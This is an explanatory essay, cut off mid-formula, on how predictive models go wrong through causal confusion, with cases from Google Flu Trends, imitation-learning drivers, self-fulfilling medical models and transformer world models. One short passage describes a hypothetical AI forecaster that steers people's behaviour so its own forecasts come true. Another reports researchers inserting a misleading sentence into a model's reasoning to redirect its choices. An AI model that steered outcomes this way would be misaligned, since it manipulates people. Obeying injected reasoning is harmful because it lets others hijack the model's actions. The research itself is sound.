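Google blamed the errors on heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 season, which Copeland and colleagues concluded had led concerned people to search for flu. The tool already had a filter for sudden jumps in searches, but its designers expected news-driven jumps to last three to seven days, and this one lasted all season. When the *New York Times* printed one of the model's queries in 2008, traffic on that query increased immediately, which is direct evidence that publicity could affect the inputs. Google kept the rest of the queries secret for this reason, which also prevented outsiders from checking its explanation of the errors.

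Lazer and colleagues doubt that news coverage was the main cause. It doesn't explain the large proportional errors of 2011–12, and they think coverage was probably heavier during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic, when the same model did well. The second objection is weaker than the first because Google fitted the 2009 model to data that included the bird flu scare and the first pandemic wave, and so had chosen queries that tracked flu well in those periods. Good results there are weak evidence of how the model would perform in a new scare.

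Some of the error came from using an old model, which Google had not refitted since 2009. Copeland and colleagues found that the same model, retrained on data up to 2012, would have given 8.21% for the worst week instead of 10.56%. Retraining would therefore have removed just under 40% of that week's error, and something else must explain the rest.

The remaining possible cause is changes to Google's search service. In June 2011, Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches, so a general search about flu could lead to a suggestion about flu treatments. The run of high estimates began that August. In February 2012, Google reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough, which may have prompted more searches about how to tell a cold from flu. Searches about flu treatments and about telling the two illnesses apart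 both closely tracked the errors in Flu Trends.

If this explanation is right, Google's engineers prompted extra searches when they improved the search page for users and advertisers, and Flu Trends counted those searches as extra flu. Its equation had no term for the page's design. A causal model would have needed to include at least page design, illness and public concern as separate influences on what people type.

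The evidence is still circumstantial. The timing fits and the searches correlate with the errors, but a worried public would also search for treatments. Google could have settled the question by withholding the suggestions from a random group of users and comparing their searches with everyone else's. No such experiment appears in the published accounts. News coverage and changes to the search page probably both contributed, but nobody has established how much each did.

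### Signs that were available at the time

People could notice the problem without knowing its cause. The errors were strongly correlated from one week to the next, so an overestimate one week was a good reason to expect another the next. The CDC's figures arrived a week or two late, but that was soon enough to reveal a run of errors that lasted two years. Outsiders could also see the problem in public data. Winstein (2013), in *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*, plotted the data as they stood on 26 January and found a gap of 6.3 percentage points between Google's estimate and the CDC's figure for the week ending a few days earlier.

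The table below, based on figures Google later published, shows how much a very simple correction could have helped. The fourth column is each Flu Trends estimate minus the error from two weeks earlier. The last column uses no search data and repeats the CDC figure from two weeks earlier.

| Week beginning | CDC figure | Flu Trends | Flu Trends, corrected | Old CDC figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
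| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 8.28% | 6.07% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 6.59% | 4.65% |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 3.63% | 4.33% |

The correction lags while the error is growing, then catches up. The old CDC figure does best in all three weeks, partly because flu levels were fairly steady in January. It would do worse at the start of an epidemic, when an early warning is most useful. Over the longer period after its 2009 update, though, Flu Trends had an average error of 0.486 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for a model based on older CDC figures and the time of year. Adding the searches to that model reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches contained useful information that the official figures lacked.

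### Combining searches with recent counts

Lazer and colleagues set out a combined model of this kind. If f is the CDC figure, g is the Flu Trends estimate and t is the current week, their equation is

fₜ = α + β₁gₜ + β₂fₜ₋₂ + β₃(gₜ₋₂ − fₜ₋₂) + β₄(gₜ₋₃ − fₜ₋₃) + seasonal effect

The terms in brackets are the errors from two and three weeks ago. If Flu Trends has been overestimating flu, the model can learn to lower its current estimate, regardless of why people searched more.

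In its first repair, in autumn 2013, Google instead reduced the influence of searches during heavy news coverage and switched to elastic net regression, which gives each query its own weight and shrinks the less useful weights. The errors became smaller, but the estimates were still too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, and the estimated peak was about 30% above the CDC's. Over 30 of those weeks, the average error was 0.211 points for Flu Trends and 0.085 for the combined model. That period is too short to be conclusive nationally, but the combined model's improvement was statistically significant when Lazer and colleagues compared results across regions. They also worried that discounting searches during heavy coverage could hide a real epidemic that was in the news.

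For the 2014–15 season, Google began feeding CDC data into Flu Trends as the season went on, as Stefansen (2014) announced in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*. Google closed the public site in August 2015 and, according to its post *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015), passed its search data to the CDC and university researchers.

Harvard researchers published a more thorough repair, ARGO, in 2015. It uses recent CDC figures alongside the searches and keeps refitting to the last two years of data, so a query that stops tracking flu gradually loses its weight. According to a press report that The Living Library reposted, the researchers excluded winter topics such as the Oscars, and ARGO clearly beat Flu Trends from March 2009 to July 2015. ARGO can adjust without anyone knowing why a query stopped working, but only after official counts arrive.

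Flu forecasting in the United States now depends heavily on such counts. In FluSight, a CDC programme, research groups submit new forecasts of hospital admissions each week during the season. They give probabilities for a range of outcomes, and the CDC combines their forecasts into an ensemble.

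## A driver trained by imitation that mistakes its own actions for causes

Flu Trends only published estimates. A system that acts on its predictions also changes the data it receives next, so it can go wrong in another way.

In imitation learning, engineers record an expert doing a task and train a network to predict the expert's actions. The network then does the task itself by taking whatever action it predicts. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical case where this fails. A network learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driver's actions well but drives badly, whereas an identical network drives well if the dashboard is masked out.

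Some invented figures show why the light predicts braking so well. Suppose the driver brakes for two seconds in every forty and the camera takes ten images a second. The light in each image shows what the driver was doing a tenth of a second earlier, so the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only when braking starts and when it stops. That is two images in 400, so the rule is 99.5% accurate. A network could do slightly better by also watching the road, but training would reward this on only those two images.

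When the rule controls the car, the light comes on only after the car brakes, and the car brakes only if the light is on, so the car never brakes. It would still match the human driver 95% of the time, but the other 5% is when the car needs to brake.

In the recordings, a human driver who had seen the road pressed the pedal, so the light reliably indicated a hazard. Once the system drives, the light reflects only the system's last action. In the invented example, P(brake | light on) is 95% for the human driver. But if somebody switched the light on by hand, she would brake only 5% of the time, so P(brake | do(light on)) is 5%. As with the coloured digits, held-out recordings would not reveal the problem, because the same driver produced them.

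### Five tasks with a planted cue

To test this, de Haan and colleagues used five simulated tasks. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to get up a hill. Hopper involves controlling a one-legged robot. The other three tasks were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The expert demonstrations came from programs that had learned by trial and error. For each task, the researchers trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action among the inputs. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen.

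All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. With more demonstrations, the networks without the extra input approached the expert's score, but those with it either needed far more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the extra input improved predictions on held-out demonstrations but made the network play worse.

The cue in these tasks was added deliberately, but similar cues occur naturally in driving. The researchers reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, some with a record of the car's past positions and some without. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

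| Input | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The collision figures varied widely, so the difference is less certain than it looks in the table. But ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the pattern, because it would have made the predictions on held-out data worse, and they were better.

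### Finding the real causes by trial

Statistics on the recordings alone could not identify the right inputs. In MountainCar, every input carried information about the expert's action, including the planted one. A standard test for causes checks whether an input still adds information once the previous state and action are known. No input added more than 0.03 bits, so by this test none would have counted as a cause of the expert's actions. The inputs added so little because the car's previous position, speed and action exactly determine its current position and speed.

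De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then let it play with different subsets hidden and recorded the total score each time. They used a linear regression to estimate which inputs helped, and favoured those inputs in later trials. In a second version, they asked the expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions varied most between subsets.

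In MountainCar and Hopper, after a few dozen trial runs, the method had kept the true causes, dropped the planted cue, and scored close to a network trained without the cue. It also improved play in all three Atari games, and in Pong and UpNDown it matched a network trained without the cue on the same compressed images. Asking the expert worked in MountainCar and Hopper with far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert about situations the learner gets into, but it didn't work in the Atari games.

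The method also needs inputs that separate causes from irrelevant cues. When the researchers mixed the MountainCar inputs, the method's score fell from −137 to −145 when it used trial runs and from −140 to −165 when it questioned an expert. Each trial run also puts a possibly bad driver in control, which is harmless in Pong but could cause a crash on a road. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people look to discourage networks from relying on the wrong cues.

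### Treating a choice as evidence

The network in the brake-light example could see the road, but sometimes the expert knew something that isn't in the recordings, and then choosing different inputs won't help. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats both problems as the effect of a hidden common cause. In the driving case, that cause is the hazard that leads to both the braking and the light.

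*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize. A model sees many of these games but not what the expert knew, and correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize.

Now the model has to choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as though it had observed the expert making it, Bayes' rule gives

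P(prize in 1 | chose 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

But the model's choice had the same probability, q, wherever the prize was. Treating the choice as an intervention gives

P(prize in 1 | do(chose 1)) = (½ × q) / (½ × q + ½ × q) = ½

The second answer is right. A model that uses the first answer predicts with certainty that it will win whichever box it picks, but half the time the box contains a frog. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

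The correct calculation depends on knowing the causal structure. If a host waited for the choice and then put the prize in the chosen box, the recorded games would look the same, but choosing box 1 really would guarantee a prize there.

The error can grow when the model chooses repeatedly. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitating this expert picks machine 3 and wins nothing.

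| Belief that machine 3 is best | Odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the pick | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| After the loss, treating the pick as an intervention | 1 to 12 | 7.7% |
| After the loss, treating the pick as an observation | 1 to 2 | 33.3% |

The loss divides the odds by three in both cases. But the expert is six times as likely to pick a machine if it is the best one, so treating the pick as an observation multiplies the odds by six. Each losing pick therefore doubles the odds that the machine is the best. After ten straight losses, the model would assign a 99.6% probability to that machine being the best.

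Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of each kind, with 20 picks per run. When the model treated its picks as observations, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those, it chose the same machine 19 times although only five of the 20 picks paid out. When it treated its picks as interventions, it came to favour the best machine in all three runs.

### Language models that read their own output

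A language model writes by predicting the next word from the text so far, including the words it has just produced. It learned from text whose writers often knew more than they wrote down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* gives the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then becomes part of the model's input and looks like a statement by someone who knew who the author was, so the model may treat it as fact.

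Ortega and colleagues expect this to matter little when the text already contains the relevant facts, but a lot when the text is ambiguous and the model can't find out more.

A model's own reasoning can strongly affect its actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning in a grid task and added a sentence claiming that, on a second look, its second-favourite move was correct. The model switched every time when it had given its original choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 95% or more. A comparison with neutral sentences of a similar form indicated that the meaning of the added sentence caused most of the effect. This does not show that models delude themselves in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the misleading sentence. A model that had really looked again would also be right to give the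 result some weight.

Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model choose an action during training and then having the expert reveal what they would have done. Training penalises the model for having given the expert's action a low probability. The model's own choice remains in its input, but the model learns not to treat it as evidence. This method requires an expert who is present and knows the hidden facts. Recordings are not enough, because they don't show what would have happened after the model chose differently from the expert. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

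### Further training on the model's own behaviour

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, the repair is to train the model further on its own behaviour, which doesn't require an expert. The paper tests this on auto-suggestive delusion, its name for self-delusion, and on a related failure it calls predictor-policy incoherence.

The delusion test used a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten settings were always the same, but the last five varied, and only the experts in the training games knew them. Those experts never had to retry a switch, so the model learned to treat any switch that had been flipped as correctly set. It then treated its own guesses as correct too. Further training on its own games, with failures labelled as failures, cut the gap between its forecasts of success and the true probabilities from 1.39 to 0.18.

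Its success rate at opening the lock barely changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%. The extra training removed a false belief but could not reveal the hidden settings. The expert games were still valuable, because a model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time.

The repair works because the model's own choices don't depend on the hidden settings. In data from its own games, the success rate after a choice is the same as it would be if someone made that choice from outside, so ordinary prediction gives the right answer without any causal notation. But the data must include what actually happened. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text goes onto the web and then back into its training data, the model will only confirm its own mistakes.

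Predictor-policy incoherence occurs when a model chooses a move without accounting for how it will play later. Suppose a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, because most who started with a diamond later chose a heart and lost. A model asked to play like a winner therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. It would do better to always start with a diamond, because it would then choose diamonds in the other two rounds and win.

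The following figures come from working through the game by hand, assuming the model retrains on all its own games and again plays like the winners of those games.

| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model playing like a winner | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |

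The paper proves that repeating this process leads to optimal play in any finite game of a certain kind, as long as the original players tried every move sometimes. It also tests the process on noughts and crosses against a random opponent, with a win scoring 1 and a draw ½. After two rounds of further training, the model's average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it went first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it went second. The paper's measure of incoherence did not fall consistently, although in theory it only has to fall in the long run.

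These were small models playing simple games. The paper suggests that training language models to be assistants helps partly for the same reason, but it did not test this.

In *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026), a language model can suggest that one thing causes another, but the agent stores the claim in memory only after observing the effects of an intervention. A rule that only compared cases with and without the intervention wrongly accepted 94.4% of "synchronized readouts", signals that change together with the real target, as a brake light changes with the brakes. Also checking whether unrelated interventions seemed to produce the same effect reduced the rate to 5.6%.

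### Actions that keep confirming a false belief

Learning from the results of one's own actions only helps if those actions can reveal the mistake. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, describe an imaginary tribe, the Aitions, who have never missed their ritual before sunrise and believe the sun would not rise without it.

| | If they perform the ritual | If they don't |
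| --- | --- | --- |
| The Aitions' model | The sun rises | The sun doesn't rise |
| The true model | The sun rises | The sun rises |

Every prediction they make comes true, so they are perfectly calibrated and their log loss is zero. They could find out that they are wrong only by skipping the ritual, which their model predicts would be a disaster. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, meaning that the action is the best one given the beliefs and its results never change those beliefs.

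They contrast this with the story of a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People began breeding cobras to collect the money, some of the snakes escaped, and the cobra population grew. The governor was also wrong about cause and effect, but he had chosen the policy himself and its results exposed his error, so he could withdraw the bounty.

Halpern and colleagues prove that, in a world without randomness, an agent whose initial set of possible models includes the true one will eventually reach a steady state, though its beliefs may still be false. With randomness, an agent that has left out the true model may switch between actions forever. They also consider an agent that knows it may have overlooked something and values surprises. It will try an uncertain action only if its familiar ones seem poor enough. This would not help the Aitions much, because they are happy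 with the sunrise.

A prediction can also make itself true, as when traders move the price they are predicting. *Predictors as Agents* describes a hypothetical AI system that forecasts that Alice will denounce Bob. The forecast leads Bob to spread rumours about her, and she then denounces him. A forecast that she will support him could also make itself true. If the system gives one self-fulfilling forecast 70% of the time and another 30%, the outcomes it learns from occur in the same proportions, so training gives it no reason to shift towards the outcome that is easier to predict. The post originally argued that a system trained for accuracy would steer towards the more predictable future, but its author later withdrew this argument.

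### Medical predictions that do harm and look better for it

Doctors often use predictions to decide whom to treat, so a prediction can help bring about the outcome it describes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital starts treating only the patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment, even though they would benefit most from it because their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

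Suppose there are equal numbers of patients with each kind of tumour. The survival figures are invented.

| Tumour | Model's prediction | Survival when everyone is treated | Treated under the new policy? | Survival under the new policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | Yes | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | No | 20% |

The policy kills one in five patients with fast-growing tumours. Yet the model now ranks patients better, and its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups differ more. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

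The opposite also happens. If doctors give extra treatment to high-risk patients and it works, their outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw it even though it was saving lives.

Calibration would reveal a change in the invented example, because the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But calibration would also change if the model had helped patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where treatment made no difference. Their proofs assume that the model divides patients into two groups and that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, so real cases will often be less clear-cut.

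Retraining could make the harm harder to see. A model fitted to the new records would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours. That prediction would be well calibrated and would seem to justify withholding treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital denies ECMO to patients with a low predicted chance of survival, it won't find out when improvements to the technology would have saved them.

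A prediction can block learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases where the prediction affects only how the outcome comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, no one can tell from the records whether treatment would have saved them.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, or learning from cases where doctors continued treatment despite a prediction of a poor outcome. The second option works only if such cases exist, and doctors may have had good reasons to treat those patients differently, as they did with the asthma patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomised trial that gives only some caregivers access to the model. Comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers'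 patients would show whether using the model helps, however accurate its predictions are.

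## Route and orbit predictors that lack a correct model of the world

Researchers can check a route predictor against a street map, but they can't check a medical model the same way because nobody has a complete and correct description of how patients respond to treatment. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. They compared the results with the real streets to see whether the networks had acquired a world model, an internal representation of how an environment is built and how it changes. Nearly every turn the networks predicted was legal, but the networks trained on efficient routes failed most tests of whether they had a consistent map, and a single detour was usually enough to ruin a route.

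The researchers took the start and end points of recorded taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as north or south-west. The training data did not include the map itself. The networks were transformers, the design behind most language models, with either 89 million or 1.5 billion parameters.

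The first network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes. The second learned from 31 million routes that were the shortest after the researchers randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic. The third learned from 91 million random walks. The networks' routes between new pairs of places were valid 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

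### Two tests of a consistent map

Imagine a straight two-way street with four junctions, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. A car can go only east from junction 1, only west from junction 4, and either way from junction 2 or 3.

From junction 1, "east" leads to junction 2, and so does "east, east, west". Both routes leave the car in the same place, so the same continuations must be legal after each. Vafa and colleagues' first test, sequence compression, checks whether a network allows the same continuations after both.

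The routes "east" and "east, east" lead to junctions 2 and 3, which allow the same next turns, so looking one step ahead can't distinguish them. But continuing "east, east" is legal from junction 2 and runs off the end of the street from junction 3. The second test, sequence distinction, checks whether a network accepts such a continuation from one junction and rejects it from the other.

On this street, a rule that always reversed the last turn would score 100% for legal next turns without tracking where the car was, but it would fail both tests.

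For the Manhattan routes, the researchers counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. The last column below shows the share of real differences between two places that the network detected.

| Routes used in training | Next turn legal | Same place, same continuations | Different places told apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 10% | 20% |
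| Shortest, with altered street lengths | Nearly 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 50% | 100% |

A high score for legal next turns is weak evidence that a predictor has learned a map, because most next turns are easy to get right. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A predictor that gave every column the same probability, regardless of earlier moves, would propose a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

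### The reconstructed map and the detours

The researchers collected the networks' routes between 6,400 pairs of places and used a program to draw a street map that fit them. The program used real streets wherever it could and added false ones only when a route could not be drawn without them. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map looked little like Manhattan. It had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could only exist as flyovers. The researchers also took correct routes and corrupted turns at random, at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

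They then replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal turns that left a valid way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of replacing each turn | Shortest routes | Altered street lengths | Random walks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

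At 1%, almost any detour seems to have been enough to make these two networks produce an invalid route. The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so if the test routes were similar, about 32% of them would have had at least one turn replaced. The share of valid routes fell by 30 points. With altered street lengths, the routes average about 52 turns, so about 41% would have been affected, and the share of valid routes fell by 44 points.

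Efficient routes never include a wrong turn followed by a recovery, so these networks had no examples of one. They could do well in training by continuing familiar sequences of turns towards a destination. A forced turn is an intervention that brings the car to a junction in an unfamiliar way. A system with a correct map could still identify the legal turns, since they depend only on where the car is. The random walks contained wrong turns of every kind, which probably explains why the network trained on them did so much better. Even so, its share of valid routes fell to 51% when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. These failures are consistent with a theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a world model, because a network that fails after one detour is far from general.

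### Planets without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits well enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later found a law of force that explained the orbits and applied to much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer trained only to predict planets' positions had learned anything like Newton's law. The transformer had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

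The researchers then trained it further to predict the strength of the force on a planet, using about 9,000 simulated systems. They summarised its answers with symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. Five samples of the network's answers gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which makes the force the same at any distance. Three of the five formulas left out distance, and none contained distance and both masses. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple prediction method, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

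This shows that the network, after this further training, didn't predict forces as Newton's law requires. It doesn't show that the network contained five laws of gravity, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the network's answers follow no simple rule, the formula will depend on the sample.

A model can predict an orbit perfectly without identifying the law behind it. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity with a spring-like pull that grows in proportion to distance. If both pulls equal 1 at distance 1, a planet that starts there at the right sideways speed follows exactly the same circle under either law. A recording of that circle, however long or precise, would be the same under both laws. But if the planet is released from rest at distance 2, its initial acceleration is ¼ under gravity and 2 under the spring.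 Like the taxi's detour, the release starts from a position that the recording never covered.

Vafa and colleagues' solar systems had orbits of many sizes and shapes, so their data contained enough information to rule out the spring. But the network could predict these orbits without computing any forces, for example by continuing an ellipse.

### Looking inside the networks

All these tests evaluate a network by its outputs. Other researchers have studied internal activity, most often in networks trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a probe, a small separate model, to read the board position from such a network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The researchers therefore edited the activity until the probe read a board with one square changed, and the network's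 predicted moves changed to match. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and made similar edits with simple addition.

This is good evidence that a network can acquire and use a model of the board only by predicting moves. How complete the model is seems to depend on the training data. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello network trained on synthetic games did well on both consistency tests and coped with forced moves, whereas one trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as the researchers forced a move. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues further trained networks to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones.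 *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also cites an analysis that found that the Othello network's model of the board was fragmented.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, applied the editing method to the Manhattan network trained on random walks. They found a distinct pattern of activity for almost every junction and could read the car's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of junctions. In 200 trials, they replaced the pattern for the car's true junction with the pattern for another junction one move from the destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the second junction 93% of the time. It never chose that turn when they left the pattern alone, and chose it 8% of the time when they used patterns for random junctions. With a probe, they could also identify where a legal turn led in 89% of cases.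 These results show that the network had a largely correct map and used it to choose turns.

Its routes still went wrong because it sometimes confused one junction with another. The patterns for thousands of junctions overlap, and when a long ride was still far from its destination, the pattern for the true junction weakened until another sometimes became stronger. Such rides were very rare in training, where the destination was typically nine moves from the start, compared with 32 in the map test. Many of these confusions did no harm, because junctions with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct pattern, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success under deliberately awkward detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so either the repair was incomplete or something else also causes errors.

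For this network, then, the reconstructed map was misleading. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion holds up much better for the networks trained on efficient routes. Beckmann and colleagues could read the position with at least 90% accuracy at only 13% to 17% of junctions in those networks, which almost never survived the detour test. (Vafa and colleagues had read the right junction in over 90% of examples. But counting examples gives busy junctions more weight than quiet ones.)

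The network's design matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that adding layers substantially improved results on the Manhattan task, while widening the layers hardly helped. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a deep, narrow network of this kind, with about 88 million parameters and trained on the same sort of random walks, scored 77.5% on detours, while the 1.5-billion-parameter network scored 63.1%.

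### Two replies to the orbit result

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. It had learned this only partly by the end of training, so its internal representation of a circular orbit was a set of fuzzy clouds. The network could hardly have computed the gravitational force without accurate distances.

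Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions the network could use. They simulated planets around a single fixed sun. The table shows how well simple probes could read each quantity from the network, measured by R².

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

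When given two past positions, the network behaved more like Newton, whose laws need only the last two positions to give the next one. When given 100, it behaved more like Kepler and fitted an ellipse to the whole history. The Kepler-like network predicted more accurately because fitting a long history is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between the two by their accuracy on ordinary orbits would therefore have picked the network that represented the force less accurately.

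Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the test itself was flawed, because training the network further on forces overwrote what it had already learned. When they left the network unchanged, a simple probe recovered inverse-square forces in unfamiliar systems with a correlation above 0.90, whereas further training could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. When they repeated the experiment, the network discarded speed and distance, which change along an orbit, during the further training and relied on mass, which stays constant. This would explain why distance was missing from most of the formulas in the original study.

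The two replies are compatible, since distances can be rather blurred and still give a correlation of 0.90. Together they suggest that the original network had learned something about gravity, but neither shows that it used an accurate law of force to make its predictions. An editing test like the one in Othello could help settle whether it did.

### Have researchers tested larger models?

The Manhattan and orbit networks were small by current standards. Researchers have run related tests on commercial language models, but they usually can't inspect or retrain those models, so the evidence is more limited.

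In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested eight language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined where everyone sat. But it did poorly on the compression test, which checks whether a model accepts the same further clues after two sets of clues that leave the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 often accepted different ones, and scored only 0.21.

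In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments, along with the force at ten of them, and asked for the remaining force values. Most of the answers were poor. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to identify Newton's law as relevant and then apply it. The experiment covered only five solar systems.

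*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks that require working out a hidden layout from examples. The models performed better when they were given extra guidance about the layout.

Newer models do very well when the prompt states the rules. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 planning problems, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program. It did worse when meaningless names replaced the meaningful ones in the problems, but it remained competitive. The Manhattan networks' task was harder in one respect, because they had to infer the streets from the routes.

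## Language models that forecast growth which then breaks

Like the Manhattan networks, a language model that forecasts an epidemic from case counts has to infer what lies behind its data, in this case what drives the growth and what will end it. In May 2026, Nick Merrill, Jaeho Lee and Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of 29 language models making this kind of forecast. When growth was accelerating and could suddenly end, generally more capable models tended to make worse forecasts of how large a number would become. When the researchers scored only forecasts of whether the number would pass a given level, the more capable models did better.

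The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. For each question, a model estimated five quantiles: 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. If a model is well calibrated, the outcome falls below its 90% estimate nine times in ten and below its 10% estimate one time in ten. The researchers ranked the models by forecast accuracy and by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable of any two models always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse.

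### Simulated epidemics

The clearest test used 50 simulated epidemics. Each divided a population of N people into S who could still catch the disease, I who were infected, and the rest, who had recovered. Each day,

new infections = β · S · I / N

recoveries = γ · I

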